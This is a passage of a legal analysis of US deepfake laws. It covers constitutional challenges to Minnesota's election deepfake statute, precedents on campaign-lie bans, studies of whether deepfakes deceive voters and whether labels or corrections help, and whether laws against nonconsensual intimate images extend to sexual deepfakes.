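
X Corp. sued Minnesota in April 2025, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment and that Section 230 preempts it, Fortune (2025) reported. The company predicted in its complaint that the threat of criminal penalties would lead platforms "to err on the side of removing" anything that might break the law, according to the Star Tribune.

X's constitutional claims overlapped with those in the *Kohls* appeal. On July 3, 2025, the court paused them until the Eighth Circuit ruled but let the Section 230 claim continue, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Deciding preemption separately made sense because a win for X could have freed platforms from the law without a ruling on free speech. X asked for judgment on the Section 230 claim in August.

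Provinzino, who also has this case, ruled on December 2, 2025, that X lacked standing to bring the Section 230 claim. Section 609.771 applies only to someone who knows or recklessly disregards that an item is a deepfake and who intends to injure a candidate or influence an election. X had not shown that it met either condition, in the extracts from the ruling that the law professor Eric Goldman, in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, reproduces:

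- On knowledge, X had not shown that its own technology or its partners had ever reported a deepfake to it.
- On intent, X described itself as indifferent to why users post, and as leaving most corrections to them. Its lawyer conceded the point about intent at the hearing, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.
- X also argued that its terms of service were an agreement to disseminate deepfakes, which the law separately forbids. Provinzino found no such purpose in them.

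To challenge the law under this ruling, X must come close to saying that it knowingly spreads deepfakes to sway elections, which no company wants to put in a court filing. But the same reasoning suggests that an ordinary platform has little to fear from the statute, since it rarely shares its users' aims. If a prosecutor did charge X for hosting a user's video, the company could then raise Section 230, a defense that no judge has rejected.

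X later amended its complaint. In the latest known step, Ellison asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the amended complaint, arguing that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. In August, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's page listed *Kohls v. Ellison* as on hold for possible coordination with X's suit.

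Of the three challengers, Franson has the clearest route to a decision. She has standing, and the Eighth Circuit said the trial court may consider a permanent injunction for her despite her delay.

In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026), decided on August 20, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reversed a lower court's refusal to grant a preliminary injunction against another Minnesota law on election speech, the state's ban on election misinformation. The order protects only the group that sued, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). The appeal dated from 2024, so even a successful request for urgent relief took about two years.

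### Laws that nobody has tested

Minnesota's law has been challenged in court, but 27 of the 31 states that MultiState counts as having enacted an election deepfake law have faced no known lawsuit over it.

States also seem to use these laws very little. Nobody appears to have compiled a full record, and an agency can close a complaint without publicity, so any count is a minimum. The known official actions began with complaints to state agencies, and none is known to have led to a penalty:

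- In Montana, the commissioner announced that he would dismiss the three complaints about Bartel's mailers.
- In Oregon, the secretary of state's office began investigating a congressional candidate named Lockwood in July 2026. One of his ads showed Representative Janelle Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek with glowing red eyes, chasing frightened children. Lockwood replied that nobody could mistake such ads for real events. He could face a fine of up to $10,000, and the investigation was still open in August, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026).
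- In Minnesota, the county attorney whom Franson sued had not investigated or threatened anyone under section 609.771 by late 2024, and neither Franson nor Kohls had faced a penalty.

Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that candidates had also begun turning to lawyers over AI attack ads. Their legal threats are weak evidence that deepfake laws are being used, because a lawyer's letter can rely on defamation or copyright law instead.

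Most of the images in the Montana and Oregon complaints, such as glowing eyes and a gas pump that dispenses money, were too absurd to deceive many people. Officials have spent months on such images, but the known record includes no convincing fake confession of the kind legislators had in mind.

Rare enforcement helps a doubtful law survive. A person facing prosecution can challenge the law without proving standing, but if the state prosecutes no one, nobody can bring that challenge. Everyone else must show a credible threat of prosecution, and the state can cite its own inaction as evidence that none exists, as Ellison now does against X.

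That argument has limits, because Franson had standing even though nobody had ever threatened her. Provinzino indicated that only an official policy of non-enforcement or "a long history of disuse" would suggest otherwise. At three years old, the law is too new to have such a history, but it would be harder to challenge in 2033 if it were still unused.

A speaker who sues at once has no enforcement to point to, but if they wait a year to see whether the state enforces the law, they may be too late for a preliminary injunction. In July 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) cited *Kohls v. Ellison* when it refused xAI an emergency order against the state's nudification law, less than three months after the governor signed it. Delay does not always defeat a challenger on appeal, though. The Eighth Circuit temporarily blocked the nudification law in October, according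 to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

Some laws are also difficult to challenge because of who enforces them. A suit to block a state law normally names an official with power to enforce it. In Indiana, the affected candidate brings a complaint, according to Tech Policy Press' *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details*. A satirist there may have no suitable official to sue and may have to wait for a candidate to act.

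### Do unused laws still chill speech?

Challengers say these laws silence people even if no one is ever charged. *Kohls v. Ellison*, the Liberty Justice Center's description of a brief supporting the plaintiffs, warns that people could be investigated simply for using new technology to make a parody. This overstates the reach of Minnesota's law, which also requires realism and intent. But speakers cannot be sure in advance how a prosecutor will judge realism, and an investigation can burden them even if it ends without a charge.

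Political advertisers still use AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, found that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, later counted 220 ads and $137 million in spending by October 11, according to Raw Story's *'Want some crack?'* (2026).

These figures are good evidence against a general chilling effect on campaigns, but weak evidence about individuals. The sponsors can afford lawyers, many of the ads ran where a label is enough or no law applies, and an AI-generated ad doesn't necessarily contain a deepfake. A national total also doesn't count the posts that people in Minnesota decided not to make.

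The evidence that individuals have held back speech is mixed. In Hawaii, Dawn O'Brien held back images she wanted to publish, but Kohls could not name anyone who had refrained from sharing his work. X predicted that platforms would remove too much, but it says it leaves corrections to users, so it is hard to identify anything it has taken down because of Minnesota's law.

The claim is most convincing for Minnesota candidates, who could lose an office over one reposted video, and for people who share a clip that has lost its label. Both groups face a real legal risk, even if prosecution is unlikely. The Eighth Circuit left the trial court free to consider new evidence on Kohls's standing, so he could still strengthen his case with statements from people who chose not to share his videos or with figures showing lost income.

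## Could any ban on deceptive election media survive?

A ban on false information about when, where or how to vote has a fair chance of surviving in court, but a ban on deceptive deepfakes of candidates is much less likely to survive, though a narrow one might. Courts struck down earlier laws against campaign lies in Minnesota, Ohio, Massachusetts and Washington, so a state now has to explain why a faked video should be treated differently from a lie in a leaflet.

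### How the earlier laws fell

If Mary Franson, the legislator challenging Minnesota's deepfake ban, gets a ruling on free speech, the judge will have to follow an Eighth Circuit decision about another Minnesota law. That law made it a crime to publish campaign material about a ballot question if the speaker knew the material was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Two groups that campaigned against school-funding measures sued, and in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), Judge Beam wrote for the court that the law failed strict scrutiny.

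Minnesota had asked for intermediate scrutiny, the test Justice Breyer used in *Alvarez*. Beam answered that *Alvarez* did not concern political speech, and that Breyer had called prosecution particularly dangerous in politics. Because the secret ballot hides whether false advertising changes votes, the state relied on common sense to show that it does. Beam held that conjecture cannot justify a limit on political speech.

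He thought the law encouraged the trickery it was meant to prevent, because anyone could file a complaint and tie up an opponent in the middle of a campaign. In one case, supporters of a school bond challenged 17 statements by its opponents. A judge dismissed 14 of the challenges at the start, and a panel dismissed the other three after a month-long process. In Ohio, which had a similar system, the attorney general reported that the state's elections commission found violations in 90 cases between 2001 and 2010 and dismissed 420.

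Minnesota argued that a rebuttal comes too late when a lie appears at the end of a campaign. Beam replied that the law was no better, since the complaint itself did the damage and no court could review it before the vote. This reply overlooks deterrence, since the prospect of a penalty in December can still discourage someone from publishing a lie in October.

The Ohio law fell two years later. An anti-abortion group had accused Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he voted for the Affordable Care Act. He complained to the elections commission, and a panel found probable cause that the group had broken the law. Chief Judge Cole (2016), in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections but found five faults in how the law pursued it:

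- The commission might not finish a case before the election, while a preliminary finding could hurt the accused at once.
- Nobody screened out frivolous complaints before a hearing.
- The law covered trivial lies, even one about a candidate's shoe size.
- It applied to messengers, such as the company that owned a billboard.
- It could damage campaigns that had done nothing illegal, yet it gave no timely help to the victims of real lies.

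The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same prohibition in 1991, on the theory that deliberate lies have no constitutional protection. Cole held that *Alvarez* had overturned that theory.

Much of this criticism concerns procedure, and a deepfake law could avoid it by covering only important deceptions, exempting those who only carry the message, and leaving enforcement to officials. But Beam required evidence of harm and proof that rebuttal would fail, and those requirements apply to any ban, however carefully a legislature designs the complaints process.

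Stewart and Littau (2026), in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, apply these precedents to deepfake laws and conclude that most of the usual provisions face serious First Amendment problems. One such provision is the power to order a video taken down. Courts treat such orders as prior restraints, which they presume invalid. They have sometimes allowed an order after a final judgment that the speech was defamatory, but a campaign is usually over by then.

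Stewart and Littau also expect time limits such as "within 60 days of an election" to fail, because the Supreme Court criticized similar periods in *Citizens United* (2010). That seems too pessimistic. The law in *Citizens United* restricted political ads by corporations and unions whether or not the ads were true. A short period in a deepfake law limits the ban to the days when it is hardest to reply. Stewart and Littau consider disclosure rules the safest option, but federal judges in California and Hawaii have applied strict scrutiny to required labels too.

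### The clause beside the Texas deepfake offense

*Ex parte Stafford*, the Texas case about the clause next to the state's deepfake offense, bears more directly on deepfakes. According to the indictment, John Morgan Stafford, a Democratic activist in Plano, sent text messages that seemed to come from a Republican or conservative campaign. Prosecutors charged him under that clause with misrepresenting the "true source" of a campaign communication. In September 2024 the state's highest criminal court held the clause unconstitutional, with one judge dissenting.

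Judge McClure (2024), in *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford*, reasoned that requiring intent to influence an election excluded very little, because influencing elections is the essence of political speech. The clause also covered messages that were true but anonymous, and it did not require a deception to be material. Another section of the code already punished people who misrepresent their own identity in a campaign message, so Texas had a narrower way to stop this kind of deception.

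The struck clause still appears in the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*, a few lines above the deepfake offense.

| Element | Struck clause, 255.004(b) | Deepfake offense, 255.004(d) and (e) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To injure a candidate or influence an election | The same words |
| Deception | Not required beyond the false source | Video made "with the intent to deceive" |
| Truth | Could cover a true message | Covers only an action that "did not occur in reality" |
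| Medium | Any written or oral campaign message | Video only |
| People covered | Anyone who misrepresents the source, possibly including reposters | Someone who both creates the video and causes its publication |
| Period | All year | Within 30 days of an election |
| Must the deception be material? | No | No |

The deepfake offense was not at issue, but the court's criticism of the election-intent wording also applies to it, as does the objection that the state need not prove the deception mattered. A candidate's staff could go to jail for a year for faking a video of him finishing a marathon if they meant voters to believe it. Most of the other criticism does not apply, because the deepfake offense does not cover true messages or people who merely repost.

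In her concurring opinion in the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals' *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford*, which three other judges joined, Keller (2024) worried about parody and pen names. She noted that Hamilton, Madison and Jay had signed the Federalist Papers "Publius" while trying to influence the vote on the Constitution. She suggested that the clause might have survived if it had covered only people who "assert as fact" that a message comes from someone else. The deepfake offense requires intent to deceive, which limits it in much the same way, though it has no express exemption for parody. The dissent in *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford* (2024) argued that judges had a duty to read the clause narrowly enough to save it.

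Texas could also cite a concession by the majority. The state had argued that once a message with a false source reaches voters, more speech may not undo the damage in time. McClure agreed that rebuttal "might not be a less restrictive means" of addressing that problem. Beam had concluded the opposite about false statements on ballot questions, so the two courts may disagree about whether some deceptions are harder to rebut than others.

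### Forgery or lie?

Supporters of deepfake laws say that a faked recording is such a deception. Voters can discount a candidate's claim that his opponent takes bribes because they know who is making it, but a faked confession seems to come from the person with the most reason to deny the charge. During a 2024 debate over a Georgia bill, a state senator who supported it played AI imitations of two opponents' voices endorsing the bill for a committee. The bill died without a vote in the Senate.

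Green's *Counterfeit Campaign Speech* (2019) makes the fullest legal argument for treating deceptive election media as fraud. Her proposed ban would cover only faked words, images or actions of an identifiable candidate, made with intent to confuse voters and distort the election. It would not cover a fabricated riot or a doctored picture of an immigrant child, even if the maker hoped to swing an election.

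A practical advantage of this definition is that officials would not have to judge political arguments. In the Ohio case, they had to decide whether a vote for a health care law was a vote for taxpayer-funded abortion. Under Green's ban, they would decide only whether the candidate actually said the words in the recording, though that might be hard to determine.

She compares fakes of candidates to several things governments already punish. Justice Kennedy accepted in *Alvarez* that a law may forbid impersonating a government officer even if nobody loses money. Justice Alito compared false claims about medals to counterfeit goods, which make it harder for the public to trust the real ones. A Texas appeals court has treated impersonation as conduct. Politicians can also recover damages for deliberate defamation.

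None of these comparisons is exact. Someone who poses as a police officer falsely claims the power to give orders, which a candidate doesn't have. Loewenstein (2024) accordingly lists the impersonation of government officials, but not of candidates, among the categories of unprotected false speech. Fraud requires that someone rely on the falsehood and suffer a loss. The argument that a fake video is conduct rather than speech has become less promising since the Supreme Court decided *Chiles* this year.

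Green argues that a narrow ban should survive even strict scrutiny, because a counterfeit harms voters, candidates and the election itself in ways that rebuttal cannot undo. The law professor Richard Hasen has pointed out a difficulty with laws against easily disproved lies: such lies are also the easiest to rebut. Green replies that the need for a ban is greatest when nobody can readily tell a counterfeit from the real thing. But a prosecutor would then have trouble proving that the item was counterfeit, and Green concedes that its maker may be anonymous or abroad.

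Opponents say existing law is enough. FIRE, a free-speech group, notes that a person shown in a deceptive fake that damages their reputation may be able to sue for defamation or false light, a privacy claim over a misleading portrayal. Such a claim might not help a candidate whose cloned voice announces that he is leaving the race, because the fake could make him lose the election without harming his reputation.

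The precedents could also change. In First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*, one scholar calls *Alvarez* "pretty precarious" because no opinion won a majority and few of the justices who decided it remain. A weaker *Alvarez* would give states only limited help, because Beam based his decision mainly on the Supreme Court's long line of cases protecting political speech, and those would still stand.

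### What the experiments found

Under strict scrutiny, a state must show "an actual problem in need of solving," a phrase the Texas court took from the Supreme Court. To defend a deepfake ban, the state needs evidence that deepfakes deceive voters in a way that other lies do not, and that corrections and labels fail.

In the best-known comparison of deepfakes with other fake media, *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger presented invented scandals about politicians to a sample of 5,750 Americans as fake videos, audio recordings or text. Up to half of the sample believed the videos, and the same stories were about as believable in the other formats. This suggests that deepfakes can deceive people, which helps the state show a problem. But opponents can ask why the law leaves an equally convincing written lie alone.

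The researchers collected their data in 2020, and people can make far more realistic fakes today. They also measured belief rather than votes. The result is weak evidence about videos made with current tools, but a state still needs a newer experiment to prove that such videos are worse.

*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh et al., 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 people. Participants told real speeches from invented ones more accurately when they could see and hear the speaker than when they only had a transcript, because they noticed how the words were delivered. But they did worse when software had produced the voice than when an actor had. Viewers are losing these clues as cloned voices improve, so the claim that many people cannot spot a good fake is probably correct and becoming more so.

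Barari and colleagues found that partisanship strongly affected how well people judged real videos, but not how well they judged deepfakes. A ban also would not stop voters who have heard about deepfakes from dismissing a genuine recording that embarrasses their side.

#### Can a reply catch up?

The judges in the California and Hawaii cases reasoned partly that crowd-sourced fact-checking was an alternative to a ban. Slaughter and colleagues, in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online* (2025), studied about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed corrections. Reposts fell by an estimated 46 percent after a note appeared, but by only about 12 percent over the whole life of the post, because much of the sharing had already happened.

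These numbers show that corrections reduce the spread of false posts, so a state cannot say that rebuttal is useless. They also support the state's complaint that corrections arrive late. The study covered all kinds of posts, though, and a fake of a famous candidate might attract a correction sooner than most.

An older example of a fast reply involves a 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, altered to make her seem drunk. It spread widely, and *The Washington Post* and others soon debunked it. *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, a law review note, recounts that California's newspaper publishers used this case to argue against the state's first election deepfake law. But Pelosi was among the best-known politicians in the country, and a candidate for county clerk cannot expect a national newspaper to investigate a fake of her.

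Reaching viewers may not be enough either. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who had been told the video was fake still let it influence their judgment of the person's guilt. The three experiments were small, with 175 to 275 people each, and the person shown was not a politician about whom viewers already had opinions. If the result holds for candidates, it weakens both the argument for rebuttal and the argument for laws that allow any deepfake with a label.

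#### What labels do

Wittenberg and colleagues, in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), tested several labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Every label lowered belief in the claim that came with the image. Labels that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

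A label on a political ad may affect the sponsor more than the message. Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy reported in 2024 that viewers thought less of candidates whose ads carried an AI disclaimer. In attack ads, the disclaimer hurt the attacker. That penalty is reasonable if the ad deceives people, but many campaigns use AI for harmless purposes, such as generating a background. A label that loses them votes for doing so is harder to defend as neutral information.

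A state could therefore reasonably argue that deepfakes deceive people and that neither corrections nor labels fully repair the damage. It has much less evidence that deepfakes do more harm than other lies, and none of these experiments shows that a deepfake changed an election result.

### What happened in 2024 and 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), examined cases that *Wired* had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In some of these, campaigns had used AI to translate or deliver their own messages. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI. The collection is not a complete count, since a successful fake may go unnoticed, but it does not fit predictions of widespread deception.

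Some of the American examples were plainly misleading. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign mixed apparently AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump hugging the health official Anthony Fauci with real photographs, and did not label them. In 2024 a pro-Trump radio host posted an AI image of Trump with his arms around a group of Black women. Stewart and Littau recount that the host shared it with more than a million Facebook followers and called himself a "storyteller," not a photojournalist. A law that covers only fakes likely to harm a candidate would not apply to that picture.

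Campaign committees openly used deepfakes before the 2026 midterms. In October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published a video in which an AI version of Senator Chuck Schumer spoke words he had really said to a reporter. The video carried a small label. Many state laws do not specify whether a fabricated performance of real words is deceptive.

The record from both elections supports a state's claim that deceptive deepfakes exist. It gives less support to a ban as broad as California's or Hawaii's, because no fake of a candidate is yet known to have decided an American election.

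### Lies about how to vote

The most notorious American election deepfake was an attempt to keep people from voting. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice. The voice urged them to save their votes for November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who arranged the calls, later said he wanted to warn people about AI.

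New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, under laws that did not depend on the use of AI. His lawyer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved its date. He also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the primary. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on every count.

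Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show which argument persuaded them, and it is not a ruling that the First Amendment protected the call. The case suggests that a statute on impersonating candidates needs to specify whether it covers calls that use a cloned voice without giving a name, and whether it covers impersonating someone who is not on the ballot.

The Federal Communications Commission had more success. In September 2024 it fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed somebody else's telephone number. Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted them, agreed to pay $1 million. The commission did not have to prove that the message was false or that it kept anyone from voting. It had also declared in February 2024 that existing limits on artificial-voice calls apply to voices made with AI. Such rules avoid much of the free-speech problem because they regulate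 how people place calls, but they do not cover videos on social media.

States have more freedom to punish false statements about voting procedure than false statements about candidates. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on political clothing at polling places but said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The remark was not part of the holding, and lower courts still have to decide how broadly it applies. Such bans are easier to justify because officials can check an election date without judging anyone's politics, and a later correction can't help someone who has already missed the vote.

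Prosecutors have had difficulty even here. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A federal trial judge rejected his First Amendment defense, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. An appeals court threw out the conviction in July 2025 because the government had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. The court did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the posts.

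The Eighth Circuit's August 2026 preliminary ruling against Minnesota's ban on election misinformation is a more serious warning for legislators. The law, section 211B.075, forbids knowingly spreading materially false information within 60 days of an election with intent to keep someone from voting. *MVA v Ellison Johnson Brief* (2023), filed in its defense, argues that the law does not regulate political speech and would pass even strict scrutiny.

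Section 211B.075 requires knowledge, materiality and harmful purpose, which the older laws on campaign lies often did not. But it covers statements about who is eligible to vote as well as when and where to vote. Unlike the date of an election, eligibility can be legally disputed, for example over the rights of people with felony convictions, and a speaker may sincerely believe that the state is misinterpreting its own law.

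## Do laws against sexual deepfakes hold up better?

Laws against sexual deepfakes will probably hold up better in court than election deepfake laws, but the best evidence comes from cases about real pictures. Between 2019 and 2022, the highest courts for criminal cases in Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota, Texas and Indiana each upheld a law against sharing intimate images of people without their consent. Four did so under strict scrutiny, the test that the election laws of California and Hawaii failed. A fake nude reveals nothing true about the person in it, so courts cannot simply reuse the reasoning from those cases. Sexual images of children follow separate rules, which depend on whether the picture shows an identifiable child or an invented one.

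### Why the laws on real images survived

According to the court opinion in *Vermont v. VanBuren*, published on Justia, Rebekah VanBuren told police that she had found nude photographs of another woman in a man's Facebook account and posted them on his page. The woman had taken them herself and sent them to him privately. Vermont argued that the First Amendment did not protect such a post at all, because it was obscene or an extreme invasion of privacy. The state's supreme court rejected both arguments. It did not treat the post as obscenity because Vermont's law against nonconsensual pornography was meant to protect the person pictured, not to shield viewers from offensive material. The court called nonconsensual pornography "a strong candidate" for a new exception to the First Amendment, but left that decision to the U.S. Supreme Court.

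Courts in Illinois and Minnesota also declined to create an exception to free speech protection. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v. Casillas* (2020) gives the example of a man who, against his wife's wishes, shares a photograph of her breastfeeding. The picture is not obscene, but the state's law might cover it. The courts therefore had to judge these laws as restrictions on protected speech.

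The Illinois Supreme Court applied the mildest test, intermediate scrutiny, in *People v. Austin* (2019), by five votes to two, although both sides had assumed that strict scrutiny applied. Bethany Austin's former fiancé had told relatives and friends that she was to blame for the end of their engagement. She responded with a letter, enclosing his text messages with a neighbor and four nude pictures of the neighbor that had reached Austin's iPad through a shared account. The majority reasoned that the law did not restrict pictures based on their content, since sharing the same picture with consent was legal. It also held that speech on a purely private matter gets less protection.

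The claim that the law ignored content is hard to accept, because it covered only sexual images. In *Ex Parte Jones* (2021), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held that a similar law was content-based because the harm came from the intimate content itself. Indiana's high court likewise called its state's law "plainly a content-based restriction", according to the Free Speech Center's *Ind. Supreme Court rules revenge porn law does not violate First Amendment*. In *Austin v. Illinois*, Austin's lawyers, Corn-Revere and London, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the choice of test. The Court declined in 2020, which does not mean that it agreed with Illinois.

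| Case | First Amendment test | Interest the court accepted | What the sharer had to know about consent | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VanBuren*, Vermont | Strict | Privacy | Knew there was none | Required |
| *Austin*, Illinois | Intermediate | Privacy | Knew or should have known there was none | Not required |
| *Casillas*, Minnesota | Strict, without deciding whether it was necessary | Health and safety | Knew or should have known there was none | Not required, but makes the crime a felony |
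| *Jones*, Texas | Strict | Sexual privacy | Knew there was none or consciously disregarded the risk | Not required, but harm must result |
| *Katz*, Indiana | Strict | Protecting people from the harms of such sharing | Knew or should have known there was none | Not required |

#### The harm

States had much better evidence of harm here than they had for election deepfakes. The Vermont court cited a survey in which 2 percent of American internet users said that someone had posted an explicit image of them without consent. In a separate survey of victims, more than half said their full names had appeared beside the pictures. Employers who search for a job applicant's name may find the images, and some have fired employees over them. The Minnesota court added that victims suffer from depression and post-traumatic stress, and that some have killed themselves.

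Vermont's court also compared the pictures to medical records, bank details and Social Security numbers. Governments already punish people who disclose that kind of information without permission, and hardly anyone thinks those laws violate the First Amendment.

#### The limits in the statutes

The Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Texas laws protected only identifiable people, and none of the five laws applied if the person had agreed to the sharing. Most also required that the person could reasonably expect the picture to stay private. Vermont's law covered only disclosures that would seriously harm a reasonable person.

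Vermont exempted disclosures in the public interest and pictures that were a matter of public concern. Illinois exempted sharing for a "lawful public purpose", and Minnesota had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, education and matters of public interest. Indiana's shorter list, as reproduced in WomensLaw's *35-45-4-8 Distribution of an intimate image; penalty*, covers crime reports, criminal investigations, court orders and password-protected backups, but has no general exception for matters of public concern. A broad exception therefore helps a law survive a court challenge but may not be essential.

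The courts disagreed more about the sharer's state of mind. In *State v. Casillas*, the Minnesota Court of Appeals struck down the state's law because it required no intent to harm and punished people who merely should have known that the subject had not consented. The state's supreme court later reversed that decision and replied that the sharing itself had to be intentional. That reply is incomplete, since someone can share a picture on purpose while carelessly assuming that the person in it agreed.

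Texas handled this problem better. Its statute, read literally, would have covered someone who forwarded a picture with no idea that the subject objected, but the court interpreted it to require that the sharer knew the subject had not consented or consciously disregarded that risk. The court added that prosecutors could not convict someone if the picture had simply appeared in his inbox with no sign that it was private.

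#### Why milder measures were not enough

The election laws failed largely because the states could not show that rebuttal and existing law would not be enough. Defendants in the intimate-image cases similarly argued that civil lawsuits were an alternative to prosecution, and Vermont's trial judge had accepted that argument.

The Illinois court rejected civil lawsuits as an alternative to criminal penalties for practical reasons. Lawsuits are expensive, many people who post the images are anonymous or cannot pay damages, and a judgment against one person cannot remove copies from other websites. A victim who took the picture herself could use copyright law, but registering the copyright would require sending the picture to a government office. Minnesota's court worried that a civil suit would publicize the victim's identity.

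Rebuttal does not help victims of sexual deepfakes, because they have no false claim to correct. The Texas court wrote that victims "cannot counterspeak their way out" of such a violation.

Goldman, in *Vermont Supreme Court Dismisses Nonconsensual Pornography Prosecution*, called it surprising that Vermont's law had survived strict scrutiny, because many other laws already covered the same conduct. The court still dismissed the charge against VanBuren because Vermont offered no evidence that the man had promised to keep the pictures private or was close enough to the woman for her to expect it. The Texas ruling covers only the version of the offense that prosecutors charged, and Yeary (2021) pointed out in *Ex Parte*, a concurring opinion, that the court did not publish the ruling.

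After the Indiana decision, Mary Anne Franks, who leads a group that campaigns against image-based abuse, told Courthouse News that five state supreme courts had now upheld such laws. In her view, free speech does not justify sharing someone else's "private, sexually explicit images" against their will. This argument is harder to apply to a law against fakes because it concerns private images.

### What changes when the picture is fake

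Suppose a student downloads a classmate's yearbook portrait, uses software to turn it into a realistic nude and sends it to the rest of the class. Most of the laws in the five cases would not cover him. Illinois's law, for instance, defined an image broadly enough to include a "depiction or portrayal" of a body, but it applied only if the sharer had obtained the image in circumstances where a reasonable person would know it was private. A yearbook portrait is not private, and the nude did not exist until he made it. States therefore had to write new laws or amend the old ones.

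The change also removes one of the courts' main arguments, which relied on comparisons with medical records, bank details and the long history of lawsuits over the disclosure of private facts. All of these involve true information that other people had no right to know, such as a patient's diagnosis, whereas the student's picture reveals nothing about his classmate's body.

The history does help states somewhat, though. Both the Vermont and Illinois courts relied on *The Right to Privacy*, an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis that inspired much of American privacy law. Besides the exposure of true facts, Warren and Brandeis objected to descriptions of a woman's face, form and actions "colored to suit a gross and depraved imagination", a passage the Vermont court quoted. A fake nude is a modern version of this, although a law review article does not establish a tradition of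 punishing such descriptions.

#### The case for treating fakes alike

Most of the harm the courts relied on can occur whether or not the picture is real. An employer who finds a fake nude in a search may believe it, and strangers may harass the person shown either way. The Minnesota court's reasoning is the easiest to apply to fakes because it accepted health and safety as the state's interest and supported that interest with evidence about what happens to victims. The Texas court also mentioned "bodily autonomy", which a person can lose without any real photograph.

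The law professor Danielle Citron made the fullest early argument of this kind in *Sexual Privacy* (2019). She defined sexual privacy to include control over how others see one's body and intimate life. On that view, a fake sex video takes away the same control as a real one, even though it shows someone else's body.

Many of the legal limits can also apply to deepfakes. A legislature can still require that the person be identifiable, that the sharer know the person did not consent, and that the image be one that would seriously harm a reasonable person. Minnesota's court observed that anyone unsure about consent could "simply ask permission", which the student could also have done.

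#### The case for doubt

David Greene, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2018 that victims of face-swapped pornography did not need new laws because they could already sue for defamation, false light or deliberate infliction of emotional distress, and prosecutors could charge extortion or harassment. This is a serious objection under strict scrutiny, and it is stronger for fakes than for real pictures, since defamation law does not apply to a true image.

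Defamation and false light depend on deceiving someone. If a student writes "AI" across a fake nude of a classmate, nobody has to believe anything false about her, and she might lose a defamation suit. The class still sees her depicted naked, so existing law is least adequate when the picture is openly fake.

The state's constitutional argument is weakest when the picture is openly fake. Without deception, the state must justify the law as protecting people's dignity and sparing them distress, and the U.S. Supreme Court has been wary of both justifications. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), a magazine published a mock interview that made a crude sexual joke about the minister Jerry Falwell. The Court held unanimously that a public figure could not recover damages for the distress caused by such a parody unless it contained a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly.

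*Falwell* protects a joke about a public figure, so it gives the student weaker support. The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that speech on purely private matters receives less protection, and the Vermont and Illinois courts both relied heavily on that principle. A fake nude of a private person contributes nothing to public debate, though a grotesque one of a senator, made to mock his votes, might.

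State constitutions can make the same distinction. In *State v. Katz* (2022), the Indiana Supreme Court first considered the state constitution's free-speech clause. Because the defendant's video was not political, the court needed only to find the law rational. Indiana may punish an image meant to comment on government action only if it seriously harms particular people in a way they could sue over.

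#### Which test would apply?

A law that covers only sexual fakes is content-based in the ordinary sense, so a state should prepare for strict scrutiny. Illinois's reasoning would help only in part, because the state could still argue that the same image is legal with consent, but not that the crime depends on how the sharer obtained a private picture.

*When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, a law review article about real images, argues that courts should stop using strict scrutiny in this field and follow either *Austin* or Justice Breyer's balancing approach. Breyer also preferred a milder test for the false claims in *Alvarez*, so his approach might suit deepfakes too. But neither approach is established law outside Illinois.

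The student's case still looks winnable for the state under strict scrutiny. The victim is identifiable and private, the image is realistic, he knew she had not agreed, and he sent it to people who know her. Telling them it is fake would not undo the humiliation, which distinguishes the case from one about a fake campaign speech. The result would be much less certain if he had never shown the picture to anyone, or if he had made an obvious caricature of a politician.

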